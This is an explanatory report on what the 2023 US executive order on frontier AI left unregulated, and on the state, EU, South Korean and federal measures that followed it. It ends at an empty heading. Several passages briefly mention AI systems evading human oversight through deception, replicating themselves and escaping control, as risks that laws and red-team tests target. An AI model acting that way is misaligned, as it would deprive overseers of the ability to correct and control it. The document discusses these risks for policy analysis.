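# Frontier AI Risks Left Unregulated by the 2023 US Executive Order

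## What the 2023 order required and where it was silent

*Executive Order 14110* was a presidential directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. It ran to nearly 20,000 words and covered visas, housing, health care, drug development and weapons. Most of it directed federal agencies to write reports, guidelines and plans. One short part, section 4.2(a), required companies developing the largest AI models to tell the government what they were training, how they were protecting it and what their safety tests had found.

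A developer that had made its report had no further duty under that section. Commentators on AI safety have since pointed to five gaps. The order did not require developers to report incidents or monitor their models after release. It set no rules for models used only inside the company and no binding security standard for the models themselves, and it did not make anyone liable for harm.

### Models, weights and computing power

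A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer questions about biology and hold a conversation without separate training for each. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of text and other data, using a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve the model's predictions. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights can run the model and can also retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards. If a developer publishes its weights or a thief steals them, the developer cannot recall the copies.

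Training a model takes so many calculations that people write the totals as powers of ten. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step, and 10^26 FLOPs is a one followed by 26 zeros. Regulators like this measure because a company knows it before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Computing power is still an imperfect measure of capability, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a military-affairs think tank, called it a "crude proxy" when he spoke to Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*.

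Because a model's abilities are hard to predict, developers look for them by red-teaming, structured testing in which people act as attackers and try to make the system fail or do harm. A red team might ask a model for help with a pathogen, or have it try to break into a computer network, and record how far it gets.

### What a president can order

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert published by the law firm Morrison Foerster on 7 November 2023, cites the Congressional Research Service for the rule that an order binds anyone outside government only where the Constitution or an act of Congress has already given the president the power in question. A president can therefore decide how agencies use AI and what they buy or fund, but needs such a power to make a private company do something.

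Congress had passed no general AI law, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress wrote that act during the Korean War to let the president direct industry for national defence, which the act now defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster treated it as an open question whether the act covered compulsory reports on AI models. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force and the Army, told Henshall that this use of the act was already "very aggressive", but he doubted that the few companies affected would sue, since nearly all were already cooperating with the government voluntarily.

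Executive orders also depend on agencies to carry them out. Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor of law and political science who tracked the earlier executive orders on AI, told Scientific American in *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* that he found agencies had verifiably implemented less than half of the required actions.

### Section 4.2(a), clause by clause

The section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. Its main requirement was that companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model report "on an ongoing basis".

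Section 3(k) defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from data not labelled by hand), has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples: a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; one that automates the discovery and exploitation of software flaws for powerful cyber attacks; and one "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Adding safeguards for end users did not exempt a model from the definition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Executive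 Order*, praised the wording on easy modification but had doubts about the minimum number of parameters, because he expected that a model with 13 billion might one day be dangerous enough to qualify.

Clause (i) then lists what the company had to report, under three letters.

Letter (A) covers any ongoing or planned activity to train, develop or produce such a model, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect the training process from "sophisticated threats". The concern is tampering, for example by an intruder who corrupts the model during training.

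Letter (B) required the company to report who owned the finished weights, who possessed them, and what physical and digital measures protected them.

Letter (C) required the company to report how the model performed in red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, and to describe what it had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the results. NIST had 270 days to write the guidance, until late July 2024. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on four subjects: whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to obtain and use biological weapons, whether it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could replicate or spread itself.

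Clause (ii) required any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Section 4.2(b) left it to the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models and clusters counted and to keep that decision up to date. Until then, interim thresholds applied:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
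- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre, with internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Morrison Foerster estimated that the cluster would contain around 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at its theoretical maximum, it would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between 11 and 12 days. The firm also noted that the thresholds in 4.2(b) do not mention the definition in 3(k), even though the reports concern only models that meet it. The firm thought the drafters most likely assumed that any model above the threshold would meet the definition.

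When Biden signed the order, no developer had crossed its threshold of 10^26 operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, some 318 times less. The research organisation Epoch estimated that GPT-4, the most capable public model at the time, had used about a fifth of the threshold. According to Scharre, an administration official told a briefing that the threshold was meant to exclude existing models and cover the next generation. Epoch also found that the computing power used to train leading models was doubling every six months. At that pace, the fivefold increase from GPT-4 to the threshold would take about fourteen months.

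Critics attacked the threshold from both sides. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought it far too high for a duty only to tell the government about a training run. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, objected to any such threshold because computing gets cheaper, so small companies would eventually be subject to a rule meant for large ones. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists predicted that companies would design models to stay just under the line. The power to revise the threshold answers some of these objections, but raising or lowering it requires an agency that follows developments and is willing to act.

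### Reports without standards

Section 4.2 is weaker than the testing requirement that several accounts from 2023 describe. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in a DC Journal op-ed in the months after the signing that companies had to report the results of any red-team exercises they chose to run, but did not have to run any. The wording for the interim period supports this, since it covers "any red-team testing that the company has conducted". The wording for the period after NIST's guidance is less clear. Letter (C) is written as if tests based on the guidance will happen, but it does not order anyone to carry them out.

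Green-Lowe's second complaint was that the order required companies to describe their safety measures but set no minimum standard for them. Mowshowitz summarized the rule as "do whatever you want as long as you tell us". A developer that found its model could help with a bioweapon and did little about it would have complied fully by reporting both facts.

Officials and analysts disagreed about what the government could do with a bad report. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, said on CNBC the day after the signing that her department would judge whether a company's precautions were enough and would hold companies accountable. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told Henshall that it was "totally unclear" what would follow if a company reported a failed test. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, believed that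 the government would step in and block the model's deployment or even order its deletion. He reasoned that the government had already used the Defense Production Act to force companies to make things they did not want to make, and could also use it to force them to stop. Blanchard thought that such a step would be "a stretch" and might bring a court challenge. The order's text supports Toner's view, because Section 4.2(a) authorises the collection of information but attaches no consequence to its contents. Hammond's outcome would have needed a separate and untried use of the act.

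The provisions on cloud computing had the same limit. Biden directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, but as Green-Lowe pointed out, the order gave no one a way to block the sale. Developers in the United Arab Emirates had trained Falcon 180B, one of the most powerful language models of 2023, on computers rented from Amazon.

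By contrast, the section on synthetic DNA carried a real sanction. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require, as a condition of their grants, that laboratories buy only from suppliers that followed a federal screening framework. Green-Lowe cited this as proof that the administration could write an enforceable rule. But the rule was enforceable because the government was funding the research. Few federal grants funded the training of frontier models, so the administration had no comparable leverage there.

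### How near the order came to each gap

The order's closest provision to incident reporting was in section 8, on health care. It gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services a year to establish a safety programme with Patient Safety Organizations, voluntary bodies that work on medical errors. The programme was to create a common way of identifying clinical errors that result from AI, set specifications for a central repository of incidents that harm patients, and produce recommendations and informal guidelines. The repository might have included a hospital's misread scan, but not a case where a model helped a criminal break into a power company, which the developer had no duty to report to anyone. The ongoing reports under section 4.2(a) covered training, weights and test results, but not what happened when people used the model.

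Section 2(a) of the order endorsed monitoring after release as a principle, listing "post-deployment performance monitoring" among the tests and evaluations that help ensure AI systems work as intended and resist misuse. But the order never told frontier developers to monitor their models after release, however many people used them. Elsewhere, it told the health department to plan for monitoring medical AI in real use and to work out what post-market oversight would require. It called for guidance to federal agencies on continuously monitoring their own AI where it affected people's rights or safety. It also encouraged regulators of banks and other industries to clarify what their firms must do to monitor AI services they bought in.

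The order came closer to covering the use of models inside the company than its critics usually allow. The duty to report began with the plan to train a model and did not depend on release, so a developer that kept a powerful model to itself would still have had to disclose it. Section 3(k) also lists evasion of human control as a danger, and the interim tests include self-replication, both of which can matter before release. But the order did not require a company to test a model, restrict its permissions or monitor its actions before giving it access to the company's code, research and internal network.

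Section 4.2(a) required companies to describe how they protected their model weights, but it did not require any particular level of protection, such as the security levels that the research organisation RAND has since defined by the strength of the attacker. A company that kept its weights on a poorly defended server could comply by saying so. The section also set no deadline for telling the government about a theft. It did not forbid companies from publishing their weights, though some opponents read it as stricter than it was. The Soufan Center's *Tensions Between Transparency & Security in Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described a provision that required developers to protect their weights and so in effect prevented them from publishing the weights. Section 4.6, on models with openly available weights, only started a public consultation and a report to the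 president, as *What’s in Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) explains.

Liability gets the least coverage of the five. Section 2(e) only restates that organisations using AI must still meet their existing legal obligations. Under section 13(c), one of the general provisions at the end, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States "or any other person". Someone harmed by a model could sue where state law already allowed it, but could not rely on a breach of the order.

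### What critics said in 2023 and 2024

Enforcement was the main complaint in the first weeks. Toner and Axios's *What's in Biden's AI executive order — and what's not* both noted on 1 November 2023 that the government's options after a bad test result were unclear, and the Soufan Center repeated the point on 15 December. In Just Security's November collection *Experts React* (2023), Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School of Business said that a later president could reverse the order and that it lacked the "enforcement teeth" of legislation. Bishop Garrison of George Mason University's National Security Institute agreed that the order's largest weakness was its form as an executive order.

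Critics also named specific omissions. Axios noted that the order did not require developers to disclose training data or to obtain licenses for the most advanced models, a requirement that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported. Mowshowitz, in his companion post, *Reactions to the Executive Order*, called the absence of liability and licensing conspicuous. O'Reilly's *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* came closest to identifying the monitoring gap. It called for regular reporting that would show whether AI systems were getting better or worse over time, and expressed disappointment that the order would not affect services already running, such as ChatGPT. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center objected to the exemption for military and intelligence uses, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wanted protection for face scans and voice recordings.

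Of the five gaps, only liability drew explicit notice at once, followed closely by monitoring. Toner, Green-Lowe and the experts in Just Security did not raise incident reporting by frontier developers or the use of models inside the company. The 2023 debate over model weights was mostly about whether the government would stop people from publishing them, and hardly about whether companies guarded them well enough. These three issues became prominent later, and California and other states passed laws requiring developers to report critical safety incidents.

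Many people thought in 2023 that the order went too far. Ng objected that using the Defense Production Act, normally a tool for war and emergencies, treated all of AI as a security issue. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, feared that agencies would slowly turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime". Mowshowitz sympathized somewhat with this worry but thought it misplaced here because the order consisted almost entirely of requests for reports. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani wrote in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that the order was good news for openness on paper, but warned that much depended on the details.

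### The legal reply, and the revocation

Biden could not have closed most of the gaps by himself, which answers much of this criticism. The duty to report rested on the Defense Production Act, and even that basis was open to challenge. A president cannot create a right to sue, make a developer strictly liable (liable however careful it was) or invent a fine, because those powers belong to Congress. Any penalty for failing to report would have had to come from the act itself. Toner told Henshall that the order put "the ball in Congress's court", both to reinforce what the White House could do only tentatively and to handle problems outside its reach. This answer is weaker for the gaps in what developers had to report. Blanchard's doubts concerned action against unsafe models, and a request for further information would have stood on the same legal footing as the rest of section 4.2(a). Biden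 could have added serious incidents, thefts of weights and internal uses to the list of things to report, but the administration chose to leave them out.

Congress did not act, and the reversal Barrett had warned of came on Trump's first day back in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled other Biden directives. Section 5 of Executive Order 14179, published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025), then told senior White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect reports on training, weights and red-team results. Trump's 2026 Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary early federal oversight of advanced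 models.

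## Which later laws apply, to whom and with what penalties

Since Biden signed his order, three American states, the European Union and South Korea have passed laws that bind the developers of frontier models. The laws borrow from one another, but they differ in which companies they cover, when they start and what a breach costs. Six questions help in judging whether any of them closes a gap that the order left:

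- Whom does the law bind?
- At which stage of a model's life does it apply: planning, training, internal use, release or later?
- What must the developer do?
- By what standard or deadline?
- Who checks?
- What follows a breach?

Section 4.2(a) of Biden's order bound every company that planned to train a dual-use foundation model, and it applied from the planning stage. But it offered almost nothing on standards, checking or consequences for violations. Nearly all the newer laws carry a penalty, but fewer of them provide anyone to check compliance.

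### California's veto and SB 53

California's legislature acted first, passing SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to the digest on LegiPlex, a legislative database, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down fully before starting to train it. The state's Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for each later one.

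Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it selected models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. A survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. It also reported the objection that a fixed compute threshold misses smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

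SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was California's second attempt. Newsom signed it one year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, creates two tiers of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory that a large company controls belongs in the upper tier. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can pass the threshold after its developer has finished the first stage of training.

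Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and publish basic facts about each new model it releases. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

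Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A large frontier developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. To penalize it, the state would have to use another statute, which SB 53 allows because it leaves existing duties and remedies in place.

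The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a defence contract could displace some of its duties. Its definitions can change only through new legislation. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but cannot adopt them. Under Biden's order, the Secretary of Commerce could have changed the threshold without legislation.

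Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up safety and liability provisions. A comparison of the statute with SB 1047 supports this on penalties and timing. The statute drops SB 1047's requirement that a company prove it can shut a model down before it starts training it.

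### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law uses California's two tiers, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office for the subject within the Department of Financial Services, the state's existing regulator of banks and insurers.

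Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act copies much of California's SB 53, and the bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly repeats almost word for word the requirements that a framework cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use.

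Illinois also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York requires this. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. Penalties have the same $1 million and $3 million limits as in New York.

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure statement to the state and whistleblower protection among the duties that begin then. Large developers do not have to meet the framework and audit requirements until 1 January 2028, so in 2027 no American law will require any frontier developer to let an outsider check its safety work.

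Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three statutes are so alike that they already amount to a national standard in practice. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* supports this view, since it reads each law as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center also expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. No court has yet decided whether a state can apply such a law to a model that an out-of-state company trains and runs elsewhere.

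### California's laws on auditors

Two further California laws concern AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of them and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 sets up a class of "independent verification organizations", auditors whom the state recognises as able to judge whether an AI system is safe. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the June version of the bill, which had two grades of standard, a minimum for complying with state law and another for systems that go well beyond that minimum. That version also provided that nobody would be liable merely for failing to meet a published standard.

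SB 813, now signed, makes the Government Operations Agency responsible for selecting and regulating the verifiers, with a deadline of 1 January 2028 according to the digest on CalMatters' legislative tracker. Newsom has told agencies to move faster. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire a verifier. The committee noted in July that California had not enacted any requirement for independent audits, and a mandate was still only a proposal in November.

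### The European Union, South Korea and China

The EU AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category. Classification does not depend on the provider's revenue. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. They must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

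The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test models itself. If a provider does not deal with a serious risk, the Commission can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

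The act states the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that follow it can use it to show compliance with the act, and those that do not sign must show compliance in other ways. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires operators of very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, and to have a process for monitoring and responding to safety accidents. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. The Ministry of Science and ICT can order corrections and impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would hardly influence frontier developers. The ministry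 announced a grace period of at least a year before it would start fining companies.

China has no comparable law. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures deal mainly with content and users, and exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is guidance. No Chinese rule places duties on developers based on the computing power used to build a model or the model's potential to contribute to a catastrophe.

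| Law or measure | Whom it binds | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost | Vetoed 2024 | Attorney General | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
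| New York RAISE Act | Same two tiers | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; office in Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two tiers | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verifiers and auditors | SB 813: agency action due by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | None for developers |
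| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of models presumed risky above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of world turnover or €15 million |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Operators of systems at 10^26 operations that meet further conditions | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won |
| China | No frontier-specific duties | n/a | n/a | n/a |
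| US Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; voluntary | 2 June 2026 | None | None |
| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | 29 September 2026 | None | None |

### One company under all of them

Suppose a San Francisco company earned $2 billion in 2026. It trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, uses 3 × 10^25 more in reinforcement learning, and releases the model worldwide in March 2027.

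The original run used fewer than 10^26 operations, but California counts both stages, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. That makes the company a frontier developer under SB 53, and its revenue makes it a large one. The same is true in New York and Illinois, although Illinois's framework and audit requirements would not apply until 2028. The model's compute is eleven times the EU threshold. It also meets South Korea's compute threshold, but whether that country's law applies would depend on the other conditions.

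The maximum penalties differ far more than the duties do. A single violation could cost the company at most $1 million in California, or 0.05 percent of its revenue. In Europe the maximum is $60 million, or 3 percent of revenue. The American fines apply per violation, so repeated failures could add up, but a company of this size could pay several of them out of one day's revenue.

If its revenue had been $400 million, the company would drop out of the upper tier in all three states and would not need a framework or an Illinois audit. It would still have to report incidents in California, but would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. Its position in Europe would barely change. The fixed €15 million figure would apply there because it is higher than 3% of the company's turnover, which would be $12 million.

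Finally, if revenue stays at $2 billion but total training compute falls to 6 × 10^25 operations, none of the three state laws applies, whatever the model can do. The European duties still apply. To know which laws cover a model, a reader therefore first needs its total training compute and the previous year's revenue of the whole corporate group.

### What the federal government has done

No federal measure in force binds this company. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, lets developers submit advanced models to the government for early testing, but it does not require them to do so or to obtain a licence before release. On the first of the six questions, it is therefore weaker than Biden's order, which required a report.

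The White House accord of 29 September 2026 came closer to specifying what companies should do. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026), but it has no legal force, so a signatory that dropped its auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

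Congress has still not passed a general AI law. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a draft published in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations.

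On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version of the bill, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and replace weaker ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. They also report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors. The bill's chances in Congress have improved because Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Trump, who has promised not to stifle AI, would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

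### Attempts to override state law

Federal law displaces conflicting state law, a rule known as pre-emption. Companies argue for using it on grounds of cost and consistency. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a Washington panel on 1 December that he wanted one harmonised national approach. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) cautions that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about how fast companies will adopt AI.

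The argument about conflicting rules is weaker for frontier models than for AI generally, because California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and much of the same text, and Schruers's examples of conflict came from online age verification.

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, the administration tried to limit those laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws were too "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation already overrides some state AI laws, including one like Colorado's.

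Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the commission can cancel a state law. He has the better argument on the executive order, which faces the same limit on presidential power as Biden's 2023 order. The task force can still sue, and the threat alone may have some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any judge had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The legal theory therefore remains untested.

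A federal statute would be different, and SB 53 allows for one. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Office of Emergency Services may accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting scheme in place of its own. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are the main parts of all three state laws, and Illinois adds an audit.

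Some defenders of state power would still leave frontier risks to the federal government. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes the three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI", but he told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The National Governors Association made a similar distinction on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. If Congress followed that division, states would keep their rules on children, workers and consumers but could lose their frontier laws once a federal one existed, and regulation of frontier risks would then depend mainly on the strength of the federal law.

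### The dispute over companies' own frameworks

SB 53 lets each large developer decide which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them, then holds it to those decisions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. A state can avoid both problems by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, reaches a similar view from the political right. Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

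Before SB 53, a company could ignore its published safety policy without legal consequences. Now the Attorney General can sue it for doing so. But the law sets no minimum for what a company must promise, only that its framework describe how it approaches ten subjects. Companies must publish the framework, and must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. These rules put some pressure on companies to make stronger commitments, but a developer can still comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

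SB 53 provides for less verification than the slogan implies. It requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to use any. The state receives incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and complaints from protected employees, but the law gives officials no power to inspect or test models. Ziosi concedes part of this, writing that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The report deserves weight because it examines the law's implementation in detail, though one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services.

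The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that it was time for rules to go beyond transparency. He wants qualified third parties to test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In 2024, Anthropic had argued that such a regime needed years of trial before anyone could say what standards to apply.

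### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom has since taken a similar position. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting 85-page document, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November and has no legal force. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts.

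Its central proposal reverses the premise of SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards. Licensed verifiers would turn those standards into tests and run them during training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, adds that the verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings.

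Audits have a known weakness when the company being audited pays the verifier. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, experts said the state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence and should consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies choose. Illinois, by contrast, has the developer hire its own auditor.

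The shutdown power is the most contested idea. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order when the danger passed. This goes beyond SB 1047, which would have required the company to build a shutdown switch before training a model, because the company would also have to show that the switch works and the state could order its use. The order could not recall copies of model weights the developer had already published.

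The remaining recommendations include reporting critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, disclosing how much computing power goes into automated AI development, and giving the state power to limit that practice.

All of this needs legislation. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) quotes the legislative expert Chris Micheli, who expects nothing before January 2027. Every pending bill died when the two-year session ended on 30 November, and the new legislature meets briefly on 7 December, then goes into recess until 4 January. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he planned an order letting agencies start preparing before any bill passes. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes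 office on 4 January and has promised to work for "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

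## Reporting safety incidents

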